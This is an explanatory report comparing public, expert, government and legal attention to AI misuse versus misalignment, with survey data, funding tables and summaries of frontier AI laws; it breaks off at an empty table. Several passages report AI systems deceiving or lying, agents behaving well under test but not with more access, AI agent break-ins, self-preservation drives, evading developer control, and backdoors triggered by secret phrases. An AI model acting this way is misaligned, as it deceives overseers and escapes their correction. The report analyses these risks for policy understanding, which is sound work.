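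*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the metaphors people use for AI and found that people increasingly saw it as humanlike and warm. The paper suggests that "tool" may be a more accurate metaphor than "genie" or "god". It also links seeing AI as humanlike and warm with greater trust, so a person who comes to see AI as more humanlike won't necessarily fear it more.

### A survey of AI experts

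Experts are divided along similar lines. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are five of them:

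| Statement | Agree (%) | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
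| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The other four statements were about how far away artificial general intelligence is, whether current methods can produce it, whether some AI systems may deserve moral concern, and whether safety work wastes time.

Experts who expected AI systems to remain tools tended to think that people could always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. Experts who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which Field calls the "uncontrollable agent" view. The two groups overlap, since at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

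None of the nine statements was about misuse, so the survey can't show that experts who see AI as a tool are more afraid of its users. One written answer fits that idea, though. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, a respondent wrote that the most pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI.

### Whether knowledge changes belief

Field also asked how well respondents knew terms from AI safety research. One was "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people. Among those familiar with it, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with it. Another was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals. For example, a system can't finish a report after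 someone turns it off, so it has a reason to keep running. Among those who knew this term better, 29 percent expected future AI systems to be tools without their own goals, compared with 41 percent of the others.

Field suggests that some experts may be skeptical because they don't know the research, not because they reject its premises. This is plausible, since someone who has never considered why a system might resist being turned off will naturally assume that people can turn it off.

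But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety. Only about 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and many of them were probably safety researchers, almost all of whom rejected the idea that we can always turn AI off. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same AI safety fellowship. The 26-point gap may therefore mostly reflect a difference between people who chose to work on AI safety and everyone else. The gap for instrumental convergence is even weaker evidence, because it would have disappeared if three of the roughly 23 people who knew that term well had answered differently.

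Experts can also come to see AI as an agent without knowing the theory of instrumental convergence. About half expected self-preservation drives to emerge, but only 21 percent knew the theory well. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a skeptic could just as easily say that people fear AI because they don't know how it works.

Field tried to test whether information changes minds. Respondents rated the statements before and after reading one of four texts: an explanation of alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a warning about other technologies by Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and a few minutes of reading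 teaches far less than years of study. A better test would survey students before and after a compulsory course on AI safety, because they wouldn't have chosen to take it.

### The case for treating AI as a tool

The best-known defense of the tool view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that people can control AI, as they have controlled other powerful technologies, without drastic policies or a scientific breakthrough. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

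Narayanan and Kapoor base their case partly on how organizations adopt technology. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its owner will shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone trusts such a system with important decisions. They also argue that safety needn't depend on a system having the right goals. Engineers can give it access only to what a task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that controlling AI this way doesn't even seem particularly hard.

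Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help find out. They think it is more like the asteroid YR4 than like nuclear war. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement can show how history will unfold.

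"AI as Normal Technology" treats misuse as a more serious concern than misalignment but argues that AI models can't be relied on to prevent it. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether its user is advertising shoes or trying to steal passwords. The paper therefore recommends relying mainly on defenses such as email filters, secure browsers and staff training, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. It argues that similar defenses would also protect people from a misaligned system.

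Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more concerned about people using AI for their own ends than about superintelligence. They cite terrorism and cyberwarfare, but think the most common problem is business practices that increase inequality. Such practices are mostly a structural risk rather than misuse in the strict sense. Seeing AI as a tool can therefore lead people to fear capitalism as easily as criminals.

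*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) predicts that AI will change the economy slowly because organizations take a long time to adopt new technology. The paper treats this as one reason for calm but acknowledges that it doesn't apply to misuse, since attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

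### The case for treating AI as an agent

A hammer does only what the person holding it makes it do, but an AI agent can work for hours on a single instruction and make hundreds of choices that its user never sees. Someone who asks an agent to fix a slow website has chosen the goal, but the agent decides which files to change, which passwords to use and what to do when something blocks it. The agent can cause harm even when the user means well and gives a sensible instruction, so keeping criminals away from the system wouldn't remove that danger.

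Close supervision could reduce it, but companies have reasons to supervise less as agents improve. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that a person who has to approve every action will usually either approve without checking or lose out to a less safe competitor. They also expect companies to be constantly tempted to let AI systems complete larger tasks from start to finish, although they think the risks will discourage companies from giving up too much control.

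Testing may not catch every dangerous system either. The owner of the paperclip robot will discover the problem only if the robot steals during a test. An agent that can tell a test from real work might behave well until it has more access. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception but regard it as an engineering problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is more alarmed. Prospect quotes him describing how researchers caught AI systems lying when neither the systems' instructions nor the intended aims of their training called for it. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents were not catastrophes, but they are also evidence that companies don't always keep unreliable systems away from things they could damage.

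*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a LessWrong post, criticizes the comparison of AI with earlier inventions such as electricity. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. This is a sound objection to the argument from gradual change, because a technology quite unlike electricity could also spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. That argument depends on whether those limits would hold against an agent that is good at getting around passwords and monitors.

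Many current AI systems can be seen as both tools and agents. A person sets the goal, as with a tool, but the system chooses how to reach it. The more the system chooses, the harder it is to predict what will happen from the user's intentions.

### Judging people by intention and machines by outcome

People also judge humans and machines by different standards. *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, describes dozens of experiments in which Americans reacted to the same act by either a person or a machine, such as accidentally digging up a grave with an excavator. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, César Hidalgo sums up the results: "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." People forgave machines less than humans for accidents, especially when someone was physically hurt, but were harsher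 on humans when the problem was unfairness. According to Vision of Humanity, they judged a songwriter who plagiarized lyrics more harshly than a machine that did so, and considered human bias in hiring slightly worse than a machine's.

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested whether people judge a machine more like a human when it seems more like an agent. They told 625 British participants about "Alice", who was either a person or a machine, and varied how capable the machine was of planning, acting and feeling. Participants read nine stories, including one in which Alice swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. They rated how harmful, intentional and wrong each action was. The researchers then estimated how harm (*H*) and intention (*I*), each on a scale from 0 to 1, predicted wrongness (*W*):

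- Human: *W* = 0.161 + 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI*
- Machine with high agency: *W* = 0.198 + 0.215*H* + 0.222*I* + 0.310*HI*
- Machine with low agency: *W* = 0.198 + 0.380*H* + 0.222*I*

The *HI* term means that intention matters more when the harm is greater. It is missing for the machine with low agency, so intention adds the same amount however much damage the machine does. For serious harm (*H* = 0.8), the formulas give these results for an action that seems almost entirely accidental (*I* = 0.1) or almost entirely deliberate (*I* = 0.9):

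| Who acted | Wrongness if accidental | Wrongness if deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Machine with low agency | 0.52 | 0.70 |

This complicates the idea that people who see AI as a tool look for the danger in its user. By these formulas, people judge a serious accident most harshly when the machine seems least like an agent. Someone who sees AI as a tool may therefore judge its accidents harshly, while someone who sees it as an agent may care more about what it seems to intend. However, the ratings measure how wrong an action seemed afterward, not how much people feared it. The full model also explained only about 28 percent of the variation in the ratings of machines' actions.

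### Blaming the person at the controls

When a person and a machine share control, people often blame the person more. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) reports five studies about cars that kill a pedestrian. In most of the stories, one driver steers while another monitors and can intervene, and either can be a human or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. If both did, they blamed the human more. Participants gave a machine driving alone 75.6 out of 100 for blame and responsibility, but only 59.5 if a human was supposed to be monitoring it.

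The size of this effect is uncertain. When both drivers made a mistake, the human scored about 17 points higher than the machine in the first two studies, but less than 3 points higher in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes a similar pattern, in which participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognized that the automation had made the crash harder to avoid.

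Safety researchers have long warned against blaming only the person closest to an error. James Reason called this the "person approach" and contrasted it with the "system approach", which looks for all the conditions that contributed to the error. *It is time to talk about people* explains his "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Following Reason, *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* notes that blaming individuals is more emotionally satisfying than blaming institutions, but makes it hard to find the causes of recurring errors. *In Defence of the Human Factor* argues that blaming a computer user for a security breach is also easier than fixing insecure networks.

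Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a person who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone". A human operator can protect a technology by absorbing the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers focused on operators who had shut off emergency cooling pumps. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. Elish sees the same risk for the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash, who faced possible criminal charges.

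If people tend to look for a person to blame, they may remember some system failures as human failures. That could make them more worried about how people use AI, but it explains fear of careless use better than fear of misuse. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, made mistakes but didn't intend to cause a meltdown.

### When people fear the machine more

Self-driving cars are the main counterexample to the idea that people fear the user more than the machine. Human drivers are involved in most of the roughly 1.25 million road deaths each year, yet hardly anyone proposes banning human driving. People are much less tolerant of self-driving companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its license, and that safety problems contributed to the failure of Uber's self-driving unit.

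In a related pattern that psychologists call *algorithm aversion*, people who see an algorithm make a mistake may stop relying on it, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a human would. Hidalgo suggests this may be because people tend to compare AI with perfection instead of with a human doing the same job. He told City Journal that people either think a human did something on purpose or excuse them completely. People can't excuse a machine in the same way, on the grounds that it meant well.

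Fear of failure should therefore be strongest when a machine acts without human supervision and could physically injure someone, especially if it might override a person who is doing the right thing. In Awad and Levine's studies, when a car and a human driver shared control, people blamed the car more than the driver only if it had overridden a driver who was acting correctly. The researchers warn that such crashes could provoke a public overreaction.

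It also matters whether people can trace the harm to the product. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this is fairly easy after a car crash, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms cause. When a self-driving taxi injures someone, there is no human driver to blame, and the manufacturer is obvious. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice is less likely to provoke the same fear, because the user asked for the advice, could have checked it, and may never learn that it lost them the case.

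People don't necessarily fear machines most, even where they judge them harshly. In the German survey, people considered self-driving cars much less risky than criminals using AI. Quinnipiac's question is a harder test because it described the alternative to human misuse as *autonomous* AI agents, which encouraged people to see AI as an agent. More people still chose humans than AI agents. They may have doubted that AI is really autonomous, or accepted that it can choose to do harm but considered people more likely to.

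## Government institutes and the money for safety work

Governments may concentrate on misuse for practical reasons, whatever their voters fear. Misuse involves an opponent, agencies and criminal laws already deal with much of it, and the tests for it resemble security tests that officials know. Governments can also act on misuse without first agreeing on how AI will develop. British and American documents contain some evidence for each reason, but it is indirect, since ministers rarely admit to choosing a problem because it is easier.

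### Why misuse may be easier to act on

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He promised in the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, to protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) quotes Security Minister Dan Jarvis on staying ahead of "those who seek to use AI to do us harm". It is easier for a minister to make a rousing promise about outwitting criminals and hostile states than about fixing a flaw in how companies train AI. Still, such statements are better evidence of how ministers present a policy than of why they chose it.

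The evidence about existing agencies is stronger because it concerns who does the work. Kyle set up a criminal misuse team at the institute to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and said the institute would draw on the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. One of the team's subjects was AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, the government had announced plans to outlaw owning AI tools optimized to make such images.

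No government body had been responsible for the risk of losing control of AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described the institute as the first state-backed organization focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest.

Partner agencies also have their own aims. The AI Now Institute, a research group, objected in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) that working with the defense laboratory signaled a turn toward using advanced AI in defense and national security. The group considers such uses dangerous in themselves.

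Tests for misuse can build on what security services already know. According to the 2023 policy paper, only governments can run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A chemical weapons expert can check whether a chatbot's instructions would work, and hired attackers can try to break its safeguards, much as they would try to break into a bank's network.

The results can be precise enough to guide policy. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A minister can use this gap to estimate how long the country has to prepare before criminals can download a model with new hacking abilities and remove its safeguards.

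To assess the risk of losing control, the institute planned to test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves and adapt when people tried to intervene. A model that can do all this may never do it outside a test. Similarly, misuse tests measure how much a model could help a criminal, not how many criminals will try to use one. Police and intelligence agencies can guess that number from long experience with criminals, but nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that escape control.

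Officials also say openly that they prefer to focus on risks they can demonstrate. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says the American institute will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". British ministers were more open to speculative dangers in 2023, but they still called the existence of some risks "contentious". The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes losing control of AI completely as the "most unlikely but extreme risk".

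However, a risk can be demonstrated before it causes harm. A test can show that a model gives dangerous advice about a virus even if no terrorist has used it. Similarly, the 2026 break-ins by AI agents made loss of control easier to demonstrate, although people could still stop those agents. If officials avoid the topic of loss of control mainly because it seems speculative, they should take it more seriously as such cases accumulate.

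### How Britain's mandate changed

The 2023 policy paper gave the institute four testing priorities, and the renaming treated them differently:

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Testing priority | Main focus, with a new criminal misuse team |
| Harm to society, such as bias | Testing priority | Bias left to other parts of the department |
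| Weak safeguards | Testing priority | Not named |
| Loss of control | Testing priority | Absent from the press release, but raised in Parliament ten days later |

The 2023 paper planned tests for biased output, discrimination and psychological harm, and suggested developing techniques to find bias in training data. After the renaming, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle was therefore only partly right to insist that the institute's work "won't change", as was its chair, Ian Hogarth, when he said that it had focused on security from the start.

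Loss of control remained more of a concern than bias after the change. In a written statement, published as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, that the country could not ignore this possibility, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with it. The statement suggests that he put misuse first, dropped bias, and kept misalignment but publicized it less. The press release alone gives the impression that misuse had replaced misalignment.

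### Britain's work on loss of control

By late 2026 loss of control was prominent again. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. The institute warned that AI that improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". It believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. It found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more powerful systems.

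Burnham told a parliamentary committee about the letter on November 30 and said he wanted an agreement on AI among the G20 countries, with human control as one of its principles. In the same hearing he raised misuse as well as loss of control, saying that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

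In September, several other heads of state had already issued a joint statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, responded with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), which demands limits on AI that builds better AI.

The institute's main public effort to prevent misalignment, rather than test for it, is the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries in February 2026, from a fund of about £27 million, or about £450,000 per project on average. Researchers could also get computing power and advice from the institute's alignment team.

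The British government pays for only part of this. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the other funders include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon, several charities, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The outside money may be a fundraising success, or a sign that the government isn't willing to pay for such research alone. Companies are also helping to fund research into the faults of their own products, although the project has an advisory board that looks independent and includes several senior academics.

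The fund's future is less certain than its launch suggested. In February the government said that a second round would open in the summer. But the AI Security Institute later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. One canceled or delayed round doesn't establish that alignment has lost priority, since the institute may have lacked staff or suitable applicants, or moved the work elsewhere.

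The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce them. That mission doesn't prioritize either misuse or misalignment, though the word "security" in the institute's name suggests an attacker.

### The American center

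In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Lutnick's department gave it six main tasks, including testing AI models for abilities that threaten national security and making voluntary agreements with their developers. Three of the tasks concern foreign countries: comparing American AI with that of adversaries, looking for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

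The department's statement lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. The words "such as" before the list allow for other risks, but CAISI's staff would have to argue for including misalignment themselves. The statement predates the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, so it doesn't show what the center was testing by the end of that year.

Some of the listed work could still help with misalignment. The department wants CAISI to look for backdoors in foreign systems, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to control or change the system. A model with a backdoor might behave normally until it reads a secret phrase, then start leaking files. A misaligned model might likewise behave well until it has an opportunity to misbehave, so methods for finding one kind of hidden behavior could help find the other. The difference is that someone planted the backdoor, so the government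 has an adversary even though the danger is inside the model.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, argued that the government had moved from reducing long-term risk and being accountable to the public toward innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes the opposite view, that the institute's "core mission" continued under a new name. The new mandate partly supports both views. CAISI kept the job of testing models with their developers' cooperation, but Lutnick complained that earlier governments had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". He was objecting to regulation, not to excessive worry about misalignment.

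### Where the money goes

Britain's autumn budget of 2026 provides the clearest public figures. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*, puts the AI package at more than £600 million. About £415 million of that is for security, and the rest includes support for chip design and British AI companies.

Charitable money is harder to add up. Stan reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that the nonprofit Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety formerly called Open Philanthropy. Redwood studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, and it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and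 China can make AI safer.

| Funding | Year | Amount | Main risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 2026 | £165 million | Biological misuse and natural disease | HM Treasury |
| Center for finding cyber vulnerabilities | 2026 | £70 million | Cyberattacks | HM Treasury |
| National Cyber Shield | 2026 | £60 million | Cyberattacks | HM Treasury |
| Extra money for the AI Security Institute | 2026 | £120 million | Cannot be classified | HM Treasury |
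| Work on AI's effects on jobs | 2026 | £10 million a year | Structural risk | HM Treasury |
| Alignment Project, first round | 2026 | About £27 million | Misalignment | UK government |
| Grant to Redwood Research | Reported in 2026 | $36 million | Misalignment | Stan |
| Grants on middle powers | 2026 | About $10 million | Cannot be classified | Astralis Foundation |

Biosecurity and cyber defense together receive £295 million, about 11 times as much as the Alignment Project. The Treasury says the institute's extra £120 million is for testing AI systems, research and technical standards, which could address either misuse or misalignment. Misuse would receive about twice as much as misalignment if the whole sum went to misalignment, and about 15 times as much if it all went to misuse.

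Whether misuse gets more money than misalignment depends on how one classifies biosecurity. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the new lab will at first concentrate on detecting biological threats early and developing vaccines and treatments faster. A vaccine works whether a virus spread naturally or was released deliberately, so a government might fund this work even if nobody feared misuse of AI. Without biosecurity, misuse would have £130 million, less than the £147 million misalignment would have if it received all the institute's extra money. Misalignment is unlikely to receive all of it, but the example shows how much the comparison depends on a few large items.

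As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, defenses against hackers can also protect people from misaligned systems. The label "misuse" therefore fits the threat ministers had in mind, but it understates how much the cybersecurity funding could help against misalignment.

Companies have also promised the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits, access to AI models and technical support. OpenAI's share is £100 million, almost 18 times its contribution to the Alignment Project. Credits aren't directly comparable to cash, because running a model probably costs a company less than it charges customers. The comparison is also weak evidence of OpenAI's overall priorities, because the company can study alignment with its own staff.

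At the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £27 million is about $36 million. One donor's grant to one nonprofit was therefore about as large as the first round of a fund backed by a coalition of governments, companies and charities. The table leaves out American agencies' spending, and some amounts may cover several years, so it can't show how the world divides its money.

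### Whether fear drives the funding

The British figures fit Ames and Fiske's claim that intended harm attracts more money than other harm. But if officials simply followed public fear, they should also spend heavily on the other things people fear. Disinformation was among the top three concerns in the 2023 survey of the British public that O'Donovan and colleagues used. The government included misinformation in the institute's original remit but didn't mention it when describing the institute's new focus in 2025. Research on and preparation for job loss, the top concern in some American polls, receive £10 million a year.

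Security politics explains these choices better. Ministries with staff and budgets already deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, while misinformation leads to arguments about free speech. Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, to an audience used to thinking about hostile states. Public fear could still have some effect, because ministers can act on misinformation and jobs through programs that a list of AI safety funding would not include.

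The timing also suggests a political cause. Britain's Conservative government wrote the 2023 mandate, and a Labour government changed it. In the United States, the change came after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden. No poll shows a sudden rise in fear of misuse before either renaming, although pollsters didn't ask the question often enough to rule one out.

Fear may have had more effect on the amount of money in 2026. The Hürriyet report links Britain's new funding to growing concern after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused security incidents during testing, and Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become an important issue since he took office in July. Those incidents were system failures, yet the Treasury said the package would protect the country from "hostile threats", and most of the security money went to cyber defense and biosecurity. Fear of AI may have made the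 money available, with existing agencies and plans then determining where it went. The government might also have planned much of this spending before the incidents.

A better test would compare how budgets change after an attack and after a system failure that did similar damage. If spending on misuse rises after both, institutions probably matter more than which danger people fear. If each event mainly increases spending on its own kind of risk, fear probably matters more.

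Philanthropists don't have to win elections, so they can fund work that voters consider less urgent. The grant to Redwood fits the idea that they favor work on misalignment, but a single grant can't establish it. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new AI safety organizations, gives some of the donor's reasoning: the world isn't ready for "transformative AI", and there are critical problems "that no one owns". The first point is a belief about how AI will develop, and a government can fund defenses against hackers without taking a position on that.

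The point about ownership suggests that donors may choose work because others neglect it. Suppose a donor thinks misuse is somewhat more dangerous than misalignment, but sees that a government is already spending ten times as much on it. An extra $1 million might then do more good on misalignment. The donor would fund work on the danger they fear less, so their grants wouldn't show which danger they consider greater. In 2023, the British institute similarly planned to concentrate on research that companies and universities were not doing.

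Spending also depends on the supply of projects to fund. Britain can give £65 million to public health and disease surveillance through agencies that already employ scientists and run laboratories. A donor to alignment research may first have to find people to start an organization, as Coefficient Giving is trying to do. A shortage of founders would hold spending down even if every official and donor considered misalignment the greater danger.

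Stan reports that another $40 billion a year in future donations could depend on two AI companies' stock market listings. If investors lost interest in AI, safety researchers could lose much of that money even if the danger stayed the same.

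## What laws and codes demand for each kind of risk

Legislators who want to regulate AI can build on two older kinds of law. Product safety law puts duties on the maker of a dangerous product, even if nobody meant any harm. Criminal law punishes a person who did wrong, usually on purpose. A country with only criminal law could prosecute misuse but could do little when a system fails, because a court can't punish an AI system.

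### Faulty products and guilty people

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 grew out of product safety law. Companies that sell AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as choosing job applicants or running a power grid, must check its accuracy, keep records and make sure a person can oversee it. They must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning predictable use outside the intended purpose. For example, a doctor might run a child's scan through software that its maker tested only on adults. This is careless rather than malicious use, and the Act makes the maker partly responsible for it. The Act also bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Its high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them by up to 16 months.

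Fraud and deepfake laws apply when someone has deliberately done wrong. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, websites have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Older fraud laws already cover cloning a voice to steal money, because they punish deception whatever the tool.

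Prosecution can fail even when nobody disputes who was behind a fake. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted to ordering the calls but said he wanted to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a jury later acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer had also argued that the primary wasn't a real election, so it isn't clear whether his stated motive persuaded the jury.

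Families who sue chatbot companies usually argue that the product was defective. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The company and its codefendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that his death resulted at least partly from his "misuse" of ChatGPT. Here the word means breaking the terms of use, with no intent to harm anyone else. A developer has an interest in using the word this way because it moves responsibility from the product to the user.

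That defense may become harder to use in Europe. A revised product liability directive counts software as a product, and injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law.

### What the newest laws count as a catastrophe

Several newer laws cover only "frontier" models, the most powerful ones. They combine both traditions, because they place duties on the developer but some of the dangers involve a criminal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and codes up to June 2026. All nine call on developers to assess and reduce their models' risks and to publish a safety framework describing how they do so.

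New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows which risks these are. Its final version is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

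- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Only the clause on help with weapons clearly concerns misuse. The clause on crime covers both a criminal who launches an agent and leaves it unsupervised and an agent that commits crimes without being told to. A hacker who directs a model step by step seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage the attack does.

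Most accidents fall outside it too. If a chatbot told thousands of people that their chest pain was indigestion and 60 of them died, the deaths wouldn't count, because they didn't come from a single incident and the model did none of the things on the list.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Like RAISE, it includes loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which companies can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, is broader. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Developers that sign it also agree to report serious incidents that harm one person's health or violate fundamental rights, so accidents are much more likely to count than under the two state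 laws.

| | Misuse | Accidents | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Reduce risks from weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Safety rules for high-risk uses; report serious harm | Reduce the risk; report serious harm |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Reduce the risk of help with weapons | No general duty | Reduce the risk; report if someone is hurt |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | As in RAISE, plus help with cyber weapons | No general duty | Reduce the risk; report even if nobody is hurt |

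### When developers must report

The reporting rules matter most for cases like the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. Under RAISE, a developer must report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent hacked a company and hurt nobody, the developer would usually have to report it only under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. That clause applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

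Mondaq describes an earlier, stricter version of RAISE that would have required developers to report a model acting without a user's request, a critical failure of safety controls, or any "unauthorized use", if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The maximum fine for a first violation was $10 million, compared with $1 million now. The rewrite removed the requirement to report near misses for both misuse and misalignment, so the change isn't evidence that legislators feared one more than the other.

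The main rules for frontier models now look like this:

| | Computing used in training | Deadline for reporting | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
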